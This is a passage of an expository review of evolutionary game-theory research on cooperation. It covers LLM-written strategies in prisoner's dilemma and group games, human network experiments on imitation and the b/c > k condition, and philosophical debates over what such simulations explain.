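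All 500 runs in a condition use the same 75 strategies, so more runs can't correct for an unusual set. Another 75 strategies from the same model could give different results. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this and limits the conclusions to the strategies tested.

### Models that choose each move, or learn from earlier players

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let the models play directly. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after each round. The population had 24 players, two for each of ten classic strategies and two for each of two language models. After every phase, the program multiplied the number of players using each strategy by the square of

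strategy's average payoff per move / mean of these averages over all strategies,

then rounded the result and adjusted the total back to 24.

When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from two players to 16 in five phases. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out. Gemini's defection was reasonable because, with these payoffs, even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the match has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round, and here the chance was 25%. When the chance of ending was only 10%, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves, so it adapted to the length of the game. But its success in the short matches did not require much reasoning, since suspicious tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that opens with defection, took the other eight places.

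Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each core condition only once, and rounding to whole players hides small differences in payoff. A strategy with two players gains a third only if its payoff is at least 12% above the mean, and loses one only if its payoff is more than 13% below. In the tournament with the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, the population did not change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this "remarkably stable", but it may have happened only because no strategy crossed these thresholds.

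Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a different kind of inheritance. Successful agents survive into the next generation, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before writing their own, so new strategies can arise. The agents play a *donor game*, in which one player can give up resources so that another receives more than the donor lost. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes point out that each population contained only one model, that they tested only one game, and that they did not search widely over prompts.

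These rankings differ across studies. OpenAI's models were the most cooperative in the May 2026 study and more cooperative than Google's in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, but came last in the donor game. The studies used different model versions and different games, so there is no reason to expect one ranking of companies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied programs that can read each other's code before playing. The model Kimi-K2 wrote programs under one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helps. Each pairing was run ten times, and both players could rewrite their programs over the ten rounds of each run. The researchers then applied the replicator equation to a table of the average payoffs.

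In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the starting mix determines the result even without randomness. The plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can collect coins at the other player's expense. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because rules like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to program. Each arrow in their analysis depends on averages over only ten runs, and they don't report how often sampling error might reverse an arrow.

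### Hundreds of players in larger groups

The first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) reports that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when users ask them to put individual gain first.

The study used six models and two attitudes, collective and exploitative, with 512 strategies for each combination. It then simulated 512 users playing 20-round games in groups of four or 64. In the *public goods game*, each player keeps one point or contributes it, and the group splits twice the total contributions equally. In the *collective-risk game*, everyone receives two points if at least half contribute. In the *common-pool game*, players draw from a shared stock, such as fish, that shrinks if too many of them take a lot at once.

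After each generation, the 64 most successful users keep their strategies. Each of the others copies the model and attitude of another user, chosen with probability proportional to payoff, and draws a new strategy of that kind. The copied choice mutates 10% of the time. A run stops when one combination of model and attitude reaches 75% of the population, or after 200 generations.

Exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common at the end of all 100 runs of the public goods game, at both group sizes. In groups of 64, they also led in all runs of the collective-risk game and 98 runs of the common-pool game. Collective strategies led only in the common-pool game with groups of four, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's were the most common in 91 runs. No run with groups of four reached the 75% threshold, so the leader in those runs was only the most common of 12 combinations.

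The evidence for the claim about newer models is weaker. The study compares three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) with three older ones (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). These differ in size, developer and training as well as age, and none is a direct successor of another. Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same strategies whether the prompt said collective or exploitative. Its exploitative groups did better than Claude's in the public goods game, perhaps because it failed to follow the instruction. But when all users asked for collective behaviour, only Claude achieved the best possible outcome in the common-pool game at every group size. Newer models may follow users' instructions more reliably, whether those are collective or exploitative. A later version of the paper keeps Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces the other five models with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite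 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and drops the claim.

The studies still seem to conflict, since cooperation usually wins from an equal start in the two-player experiments and usually loses here. The difference in population size alone would have the opposite effect. With ChatGPT-4o's direct strategies, aggression earns more than the alternatives in a large population only when its share exceeds about 76%, so in a two-player simulation with 512 players it would almost always lose from both starting mixes that Willis, Du and colleagues used.

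The size of the groups that play together is a better explanation. In a public goods game with four players, a player who contributes one point gets half a point back, for a net loss of 0.5. With 64 players, the net loss is 0.97. A player in a two-player game can also punish a defector without hurting anyone else, while withholding a contribution in a group of 64 hurts all the cooperators too.

GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both lines of research, and its results fit this explanation, since constant defection does badly against opponents who can retaliate individually but well in a large group. In the May study, its aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, and aggression won only 2% of runs from the equal start with the direct prompt. In the later version of the study by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, its selfish strategies made up 66% of the population in the public goods game with groups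 of 64, and 79% in the collective-risk game.

The copying rule and what is copied probably also matter. In the two-player simulations, users copy only an attitude within a single model, while here they can also switch models, so selection can favor the most effective exploiters across all the models. The two-player simulations also include a neutral attitude that behaves cooperatively, so when all attitudes start equally common, two thirds of the population is cooperative instead of half. Separating these explanations would require running the two-player game under the second study's copying rule, or the group games with 12 players.

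### Payoff scale and selection intensity

In the later version, Willis, Zhao and colleagues use a copying rule with an explicit selection intensity β, and their results depend heavily on it. These are the average shares of users who choose the collective attitude:

| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% | 10% | 4% |
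| Common pool, 4 | 61% | 54% | 12% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36% | 20% | 6% |

(The middle column comes from runs in which each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. The researchers found that this made little difference.)

There is no obvious way to choose β for people picking an AI assistant, yet in the third row β determines whether most users are collective or selfish. The players in that row captured more of the possible gains as the collective share fell, from 83% at β = 0.25 to 94% at β = 4. This happened because selection favored selfish strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which cooperate quite often in small groups.

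The Moran process in the two-player studies has no explicit β. Instead, the ratios between payoffs set the strength of selection, so multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing. Adding ten to every payoff would shrink the 13% advantage in the ChatGPT-4o example above to less than 3%, even though the players' incentives would be the same. The win rates therefore depend partly on the convention that the lowest payoff is zero.

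Changing the payoff scale can also change how language models play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had each of five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, with all payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this scaling leaves the best replies and the paths of the replicator equation unchanged and affects only the speed along those paths. But across 10,000 games in five languages, the scale substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models.

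The scale of the payoffs even changed the effect of instructions. When no payoff in the prompt was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the reverse. Some differences between languages may come from the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward.

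A payoff table measured at one scale may therefore be wrong at another, and multiplying its entries would not correct it. Han and colleagues tested models that choose each move during play, so it is unclear whether the same problem affects strategies written in advance.

### What a winning attitude means

When aggression wins in a simulation by Willis, Du and colleagues or by Zúñiga Bolívar, only a word in a prompt has spread. Each player still draws from the same 25 programs, so an effective aggressive program cannot become more common than a poor one. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if users copied the best programs. Willis, Du and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to compare attitudes.

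The strategies also depend on which word is used to describe an attitude. In the later version of their study, Willis, Zhao and colleagues tried four words for each attitude. For all three models, the strategies written for "collective" in the common-pool game were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

In the two-player simulations, no new attitudes arise, one that has disappeared never returns, and the run ends once everyone has the same attitude. In the simulations with ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat, the population repeatedly reaches a state where everyone uses the same strategy, and it cycles because other strategies then appear and spread. A 98% success rate for cooperative and neutral attitudes therefore doesn't show that cooperation would last if aggressive users kept arriving.

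Chance also has a large effect with only 12 players. In the May study, when eight players use GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, a cooperative player earns about 50% more than an aggressive one. Aggression still won 22% of those runs. In a market with millions of users, chance would almost never overcome such an advantage.

Real AI systems also don't replace each other by a Moran rule. A developer can change the behaviour of every copy of a model at once, while the simulation changes one player at a time. Users rarely know what other people's assistants earn, and they may choose by price, habit or how well a model writes code. Willis, Zhao and colleagues concede that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and they describe the results as indications of risk, not precise predictions.

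Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these experiments, and the results so far do not reliably predict how those models would perform. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no noise, aggression's share of wins hardly changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4%) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2%), but it fell from 14% for ChatGPT-4o to 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Two Google models in the same study differed by 12 percentage points.

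## Experiments with people

Most simulations on grids and networks assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. Experimenters have tested this assumption by having people play the games and paying them according to their scores. They have also tested whether people cooperate more when their neighbours stay the same. In the network experiments below, each person chooses one move per round and plays it against every neighbour, as in the simulations. The edges of the grids wrap around, so everyone on a grid has the same number of neighbours.

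### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 biology students play 25 rounds in groups of 16 on a 4×4 grid. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with b = 30 and c = 10, with 10 cents added to each payoff. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 a computer reshuffled them every round. After each round, players saw their neighbours' moves and payoffs.

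The researchers compared each player's earnings with those of the best-earning neighbour who had made the other move, then fitted a Fermi curve to the players' decisions to switch. The fitted selection intensity was β = 1.20 (± 0.25), with payoffs in euros. On this curve, a player switches with probability 77% if that neighbour earned one euro more, and 23% if the neighbour earned one euro less. A one-euro gap has the same effect as a 12-point gap in the ten-round example with β = 0.1. Traulsen and colleagues warn that results for weak selection may not apply at this intensity. Defectors were also more reluctant to switch than cooperators. When each move is given its own curve, a cooperator switches 53% of the time at equal earnings and a defector 31%.

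Players often switched moves even when they had nobody to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time (only 45 cases), and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time (1,400 cases). In a simulation where mutants pick one of the two moves at random, half the mutations change nothing, so matching these figures would take a mutation probability of about 50%. Under the 1/N² rule of thumb for rare mutations, the probability should be less than 0.4% in a group of 16.

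However, these rates measure how often people change moves, which they can do without changing strategy. A tit-for-tat player who stops cooperating after a neighbour defects is still playing tit-for-tat. The rates therefore probably overstate how often people adopt a new strategy.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, found no clear sign of copying in an experiment modelled on Nowak and May's grid. They placed 169 students on a 13×13 grid with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled ones, and 58 with fixed neighbours again.

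More than 70% of moves in the fixed parts fitted the copy-the-best rule, but with only two moves to choose from, many matches are coincidences. To find out how many, the researchers kept each person's sequence of moves and shuffled the people's positions on the grid a thousand times. The shuffled data contained about as many matches as the real data. In a questionnaire, nobody claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

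The number of cooperating neighbours and the player's own last move predicted behaviour better. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. In the second fixed part, they cooperated again more than half the time if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected rarely cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this *moody conditional cooperation*. They classified 91 of the 169 players in the second fixed part as conditional cooperators, while 69 always or mostly defected and nine always or mostly cooperated.

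Differences between people may explain some of the apparent effect of a player's own last move. Players who have just cooperated are more likely to be people who usually cooperate, so they would cooperate more in the next round even if nobody reacted to their own last move. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at conditional cooperators. This restriction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because conditional cooperators may also differ in how cooperative they are.

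Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same shuffling test to the data from the 400 biology students. About 75% of moves matched the best neighbour's, slightly but significantly more than expected by chance. Defection was almost always the best-earning move nearby, so nearly anyone who defected looked like an imitator. The moody pattern appeared too, with both fixed and reshuffled neighbours, so it can't come only from people rewarding and punishing particular neighbours. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* found support for moody conditional cooperation in all three grid experiments it examined, but no significant evidence for copy-the-best or pairwise comparison.

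Hiding the payoffs is a more direct test. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4×4 grids with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. In five groups, players saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and in the other four they saw only the moves. Players who earned as much as their neighbours switched about 29% of the time in both conditions. In the fitted model, if a neighbour earned 10 points more, this rises to 44% with earnings visible and 35% with earnings hidden.

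People therefore respond to their neighbours' success when they can see it. But about two fifths of the relationship between payoff gaps and switching remained when players could not see the gaps, presumably because earnings depend on moves, which they could see. A fitted Fermi curve like the one for the biology students therefore probably exaggerates how much people copy success. The 2020 study's statistics treat every decision as independent, but group members influence one another, so the difference between the conditions is less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

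### Large networks with no benefit

Fixed neighbours did not make the biology students more cooperative. Cooperation started at about 70% in groups with and without fixed neighbours and declined similarly in both. On the 13×13 grid, cooperation began above 50% and fell to about 20%, roughly the level in the part of the experiment where neighbours were reshuffled.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest test, with 1,229 high-school students from the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25×25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where players had 2 to 16 neighbours. The payoffs had the same proportions as on the 13×13 grid (10, 7, 0 and 0). Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks,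 along almost identical curves. In 59 further rounds with reshuffled neighbours, cooperation was low from the start. Since the reshuffled rounds always came second, learning may explain part of that difference.

The students' moves again depended on their own last move and their neighbours' cooperation. The payoff differences they saw did not predict what they did next.

The result for the unequal network is weaker evidence against the simulations of scale-free networks than it first appears. The screen showed earnings per link so that students couldn't guess how many links their neighbours had. In Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations, when players compared earnings per link, cooperation practically died out once temptation exceeded 1.2 times the reward. In the experiment it was 1.43 times. So even students who carefully copied their most successful neighbours would probably have ended up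 defecting.

### Putting the measured rules into simulations

Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who either copy their best neighbour or pick a move at random. Fitting the data required 76% of choices to be random in the first round, falling to about 30% by the last. With these rates, the simulated decline in cooperation matched the experiment, and keeping neighbours fixed made little difference.

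In their 2012 reanalysis, Grujić and colleagues tried three rules fitted to the same data: copy-the-best with random exploration, a Fermi rule with exploration, and moody conditional cooperation. Under all three, keeping neighbours fixed rather than reshuffling them made no difference, even on much larger grids. Without exploration, copy-the-best let clusters of cooperators form and grow on a sufficiently large grid if neighbours were fixed, but cooperation died out if they were reshuffled. Exploration prevents such clusters from growing because people inside them keep defecting for no visible reason.

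A small calculation shows why the network matters so little under the moody rule. Suppose a share x of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round. The player now cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.4x after cooperating and 0.25 − 0.1x after defecting. (These numbers are invented, but have roughly the observed pattern.) If neighbours are no more alike than strangers, the overall share of cooperators c becomes

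c(0.4 + 0.4c) + (1 − c)(0.25 − 0.1c) = 0.25 + 0.05c + 0.5c².

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 46%, 38% and 34% in the next three rounds, and settles at about 32%. The formula does not include the number of neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) likewise reports that, in full simulations with a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody players, people cooperate equally often on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

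Several different rules can reproduce the average level of cooperation, so matching it is not a demanding test of a model. On the 13×13 grid, a model in which everyone followed the same moody rule gave about the right average but far too narrow a spread of earnings. Adding the observed numbers of steady defectors and cooperators corrected the spread. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from the Aragón students with another model, in which people weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm.

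### Stable cooperation when b/c exceeds k

Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that most earlier experiments had used games that fail the condition b/c > k, for which theory predicts no benefit from a fixed network. The biology students, for example, played with b/c = 3 and four neighbours.

In a laboratory experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds on rings of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours but declined when positions changed every round. In the second half, cooperation was significantly higher with fixed neighbours (p = 0.039).

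Another 1,163 people played 15 rounds online, in rings of about 24. The researchers tried every combination of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations with b/c > k, cooperation levelled off in the second half, and in the other six it kept falling. Cooperation in the last round was higher when b/c > k (p = 0.002). Those combinations also have a higher average b/c, which would probably produce some difference by itself, but the effect remained after correcting for this (p = 0.047). Reshuffling the neighbours made cooperation decline even when b/c > k.

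Cooperators also formed clusters only when b/c > k and neighbours were fixed. Under these conditions, people surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other six combinations.

Two later experiments used designs that met the condition. *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* (Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth, 2019) repeated the 50-round ring game with 190 students, varying how many members of each group scored high on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. In the second half, cooperation showed no significant trend in groups with some high scorers but declined in groups with none. The players knew the number of rounds in advance, so some may have defected as the end approached. Testori and colleagues also suggest that the original fixed rings were larger, with 24 players on average, but those rings had only about eight.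 Their experiment had no groups with reshuffled neighbours, so it can't show whether the fixed network helped.

Grujić and Lenaerts chose b/c = 5 with four neighbours and expected 45% to 60% cooperation. They got 30% to 40%, and concluded that the condition may need revision. But b/c > k holds only for very large populations. The exact threshold for N players, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), is 7 on a 4×4 grid. Applying this formula to the other experiments gives:

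| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c | b/c needed | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | declined |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online, b/c > k | about 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 or 5.5 | stable |
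| Testori and colleagues | 5 to 11 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 to 6 | stable in two of three conditions |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | declined |

(The figure of 5.7 is an equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues calculate for payoffs that don't form a donation game.)

The 2020 result is therefore consistent with the theory. The clearest exception is the 25×25 grid, where cooperation declined although b/c was well above the threshold. Rand and colleagues point out that this experiment had only one network of each kind, and that high-school students may experiment more than older people. Exploration raises the threshold. With four neighbours and the 5.1% exploration rate measured online, b/c must exceed 4.99, so a somewhat higher rate could push the threshold above 5.7. This explanation is plausible, but the decline in cooperation may also lead people to explore more.

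The condition's success on rings does not show that people copy their neighbours, as the theory assumes they do. Rand and colleagues suggest instead that people who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it can continue when b/c > k, because a single cooperating neighbour then gives them more than the total cost of cooperating. This can't be the full explanation, because cooperation declined in Aragón even though the payoffs there meant that a cooperator could never earn less than under mutual defection.

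*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* instead proposes that people reciprocate and think ahead. It also questions whether copying makes sense on a network, since a neighbour may succeed only because of its own neighbours. Language models may not substitute well for people in these experiments. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* adapts the ring game and reports that fixed networks fail to keep the models cooperating.

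### Reciprocity and cycles

Reciprocity is difficult when players must use one move against all neighbours, because punishing a defector also punishes every cooperating neighbour. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments* finds that people reciprocate in two-player games but tend to defect unconditionally on networks. In the two-player games, 51% of the 57 people with a fixed partner earned nearly the same as their partner, compared with 23% of the 96 whose partners changed.

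People who can choose their neighbours can respond to each one individually. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could often change their links. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Cooperation declined when links rarely changed.

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) provides some evidence that groups of people can cycle, though in rock-paper-scissors rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In the study, 354 people played the game repeatedly, across five versions of the payoffs. On average, they chose each move about a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, so the cycle would not have been visible from the averages alone.

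The prisoner's dilemma experiments were too short to show the cycle from always defect to tit-for-tat to always cooperate. In the simulated population of 50, always cooperate takes about 4,800 steps to replace tit-for-tat by drift, or nearly 100 revisions per player, while the experiments lasted at most 60 rounds with any one arrangement of neighbours. Longer games alone would not reveal this drift, because the two strategies produce the same moves until somebody defects. An experimenter would have to ask players for complete strategies, or introduce occasional defections to see who retaliates.

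## Arguments about what a simulation can establish

Real people rarely copy their most successful neighbours. How much this matters depends on what the simulations are for, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

### Possibilities, mechanisms and credible worlds

A simulation proves at least that certain rules can produce a certain outcome. In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, the philosopher Eckhart Arnold (2013) argues that Axelrod-style simulations prove nothing more. The outcome might still be impossible in reality. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which is logically possible but violates the laws of nature.

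Arnold accepts that proving a possibility is useful in some cases. The result may be unexpected. A simulation may also remove the one doubt about an otherwise convincing explanation, which is whether its mechanism could work at all. Or researchers may be able to find the mechanism in a real case. Arnold's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and even mild preferences divide a city sharply. Researchers can check whether people really move for this reason, though they would still have to rule out other causes of segregation.

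The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes the bolder claim that if the same behaviour evolves in simulations from almost any starting point, and under any process that spreads successful strategies, then an explanation can leave out the details of the process. We would not need to know whether genes, imitation or reasoning spread the behaviour, or what people are thinking. J. McKenzie Alexander, who has worked with Skyrms, defends explanations of the same kind.

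The economist Robert Sugden takes a position between these two. He argues that a model describes an imaginary world, and that we can draw conclusions from it about the real one to the extent that the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how things work. In his view, showing that a result is robust supports conclusions only about other models. Arnold wants researchers to go beyond credibility and measure the assumptions.

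### The dispute over fair division

Skyrms's best-known example is a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. People in experiments demand half, but rationality alone does not explain why, since any two demands that add up to the whole cake are in equilibrium.

When players divide ten dimes, demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, but a population can also settle into a stable mixture of greedy and modest players. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran the replicator equation for this game from 100,000 random starting mixtures. About 62% of the runs ended with everyone demanding five. Another 27% ended with two thirds of the players demanding four and one third demanding six.

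Random experimentation will eventually move a population out of such a mixture, and in the limit of rare experiments it spends nearly all its time at fair division. But the wait can be very long. Everyone in the four-six mixture earns 4 on average, so demanding five does better only if more than 80% of the population demands five or less. In a population of 10,000, 1,334 of the players who demand six must switch to five at the same time. If each of them has a 1% chance of switching in a given generation, the probability that enough do so is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰.

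Skyrms had removed the greedy-modest mixture in another way, by assuming that players meet their own type more often than chance would predict. For example, suppose the possible demands are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The mixture has equal numbers of modest and greedy players. Modest players always get 1/3, and greedy players get 2/3 in half of their meetings, so both average 1/3. A lone fair player gets 1/2 in half of its meetings and averages only 1/4. Now suppose that a player whose type makes up a share p of the population meets that type with probability p + e(1 − p). The greedy share shrinks until both types again earn 1/3, but a rare fair player now earns 1/4 + e/2. This is more than 1/3 if e is above 1/6, which fits Skyrms's finding that the mixture practically disappears at e = 0.2.

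D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why all three types should meet their own kind more often, since fair players gain from it, modest players gain nothing and greedy players lose. If only fair players seek each other out, a rare fair player earns 1/4 + e/4, so e must exceed 1/3 for fair players to invade the greedy-modest mixture. They simulated this case in finite populations with e = 0.2, and the mixture came back. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the set of starting points that led to the mixture grew by roughly 67%. Penalizing players for being choosy enlarged it by about another 13%.

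They also ask whether real situations resemble the game, which needs a referee to take the cake away when the demands conflict. Food spoiling during an argument, or a damaging fight, might have the same effect. But such disputes usually arise between people who know each other and can choose whom to deal with, so ignoring partner choice is hard to justify. The source of the correlation matters too. Children who learn from their parents may well end up near others with the same strategy. People who reason for themselves would demand more in a population of modest players, so their strategy would differ from that of the people around them. Skyrms wanted one explanation to cover both cases.

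Alexander and Skyrms answered part of this by putting the players on a 100×100 grid, where each player copies the most successful of eight neighbours. Neighbours then become alike without anyone having to assume it. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after 16 generations on average. To find the cause, they varied the imitation rule and the choice of neighbours separately, with 10,000 runs for each combination:

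| Runs ending in fair division | Fixed neighbours | New random neighbours each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the most successful neighbour | 99.7% | 68% |
| Copy a more successful neighbour, with probability proportional to success | 99.7% | 70% |

Fair division therefore spreads because players have fixed neighbours. Just behind a straight border, a fair player earns 8 × 5 = 40. A player at the border who demands six gets nothing from three fair neighbours and at most 5 × 6 = 30 from the other five, so fair division advances. A player there who demands nine can earn 5 × 9 = 45, and its neighbours copy it, but players who demand nine get nothing from each other and soon lose the ground they gained. The argument is weaker at corners, because a player who demands six and touches only the corner of a fair block can earn 7 × 6 = 42, which is enough to win some ground, at least briefly. Alexander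 and Skyrms acknowledge that their analysis is incomplete.

In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, Alexander (2000) replied to D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model that reaches fair division more reliably than their model or Skyrms's original.

The grid explains well where the correlation comes from, but it doesn't answer the objection about partner choice, because greedy players on a grid cannot leave their neighbours. More runs from more starting points wouldn't help, since the two sides disagree about who meets whom. Nowak and May's level of cooperation also persisted through most changes to the starting arrangement, but Huberman and Glance removed it by changing the timing of revisions. Alexander and Skyrms report no runs in which players revise one at a time. Their result is robust to the starting mixture, the size of the neighbourhood and which of two imitation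 rules is used, but it requires people to copy their neighbours.

### Have these models explained any real cases?

Arnold's more damaging charge is that thirty years of simulating the repeated prisoner's dilemma have explained almost nothing anyone has observed. Axelrod's main historical example was the informal truces between enemy units in the trenches of the First World War. He took the facts from a detailed study by the historian Tony Ashworth, and Arnold argues that the game adds nothing to Ashworth's own explanation. D'Arms and colleagues doubt that the truces involved a prisoner's dilemma, because the soldiers had no obvious reason to want to shoot first.

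The standard biological example is a 1987 experiment by Manfred Milinski on sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. Milinski used a mirror to simulate a partner. When the reflection stayed behind, the real fish stopped advancing, much as a tit-for-tat player would. But a fish may also advance with a partner because it is then less likely to be eaten. By 1997, Milinski and Geoffrey Parker had concluded that the data could not show whether the fish were cooperating.

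Arnold adds that Lee Dugatkin's 1997 survey of cooperation among animals contains no case that these models successfully explain. One reason is that biologists can rarely measure the payoffs. For example, nobody knows how many more offspring an ape has if another ape removes its lice. This is a serious problem for models whose results can change completely with a small change in payoffs.

Arnold (2006), in *The Dark Side of the Force*, proposes that a simulation explains something only if it includes every factor that affects the outcome and gives stable results within the measurement error of its inputs. The philosopher Kevin Zollman thinks this is too strict. In *Explaining Altruism*, a review of Arnold's 2008 book, he points out that physicists explain things with frictionless planes, and that leaving out most causes is how a model isolates the effect of a few. Arnold replies that researchers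 must then be able to tell the effects of those few causes apart from everything else. Physicists can often do this, so Arnold (2010) argues that physics is a poor guide to what social scientists can learn from a model.

Zollman also suggests that results may vary so much between simulations because cooperation really is fragile. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the simulations contradict each other. But if small differences in payoffs decide whether people cooperate, measuring those differences becomes even more important.

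The best reply to Arnold comes from laboratory experiments. Zollman cites two, both on how people help others with good reputations, and their designers credited simulations as an inspiration. Experimenters set the payoffs in a laboratory, so Arnold's measurement problem largely disappears. The experiments on rings, which tested the b/c > k condition, are another example. Arnold seems right that the models have explained very little outside the laboratory, but they have been more successful at suggesting what to test.

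*Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation* points out that simulated players can already cooperate or defect when the program starts. Such models can show how cooperation persists or fails, but even with better measurement they can't show which physical or mental abilities a species needs before it can cooperate.

### Did Axelrod need to simulate?

The economist Ken Binmore complained in his 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* that Axelrod used simulations to discover what game theorists already knew. He cited the *folk theorem*, which several people proved in the early 1950s. It describes every outcome, including full cooperation, that can be an equilibrium when a game has no known last round.

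Theory could also have prevented a mistake in Axelrod's evolutionary simulations. Binmore agrees with John Nachbar that the matches had a fixed last round. Cooperation survived because none of the 63 programs took advantage of that round, just as no strategy did in the ten-round example. Bruce Linster later repeated the simulation without a last round and got similar results.

Binmore thinks that Axelrod also overstated the success of tit-for-tat, which was only a little more than a sixth of the final population in Linster's version. When Linster systematically explored the starting mixtures, tit-for-tat did best in about a quarter of them, compared with five of the six that Axelrod had tried. When the starting population instead included all 26 automata with at most two states, grim trigger ended up with more than half of the population. In much longer simulations with mutation, Daniel Probst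 found that the most successful strategies defect first and cooperate only with opponents they can't exploit. The simplest is win-stay, lose-shift with defection as its first move.

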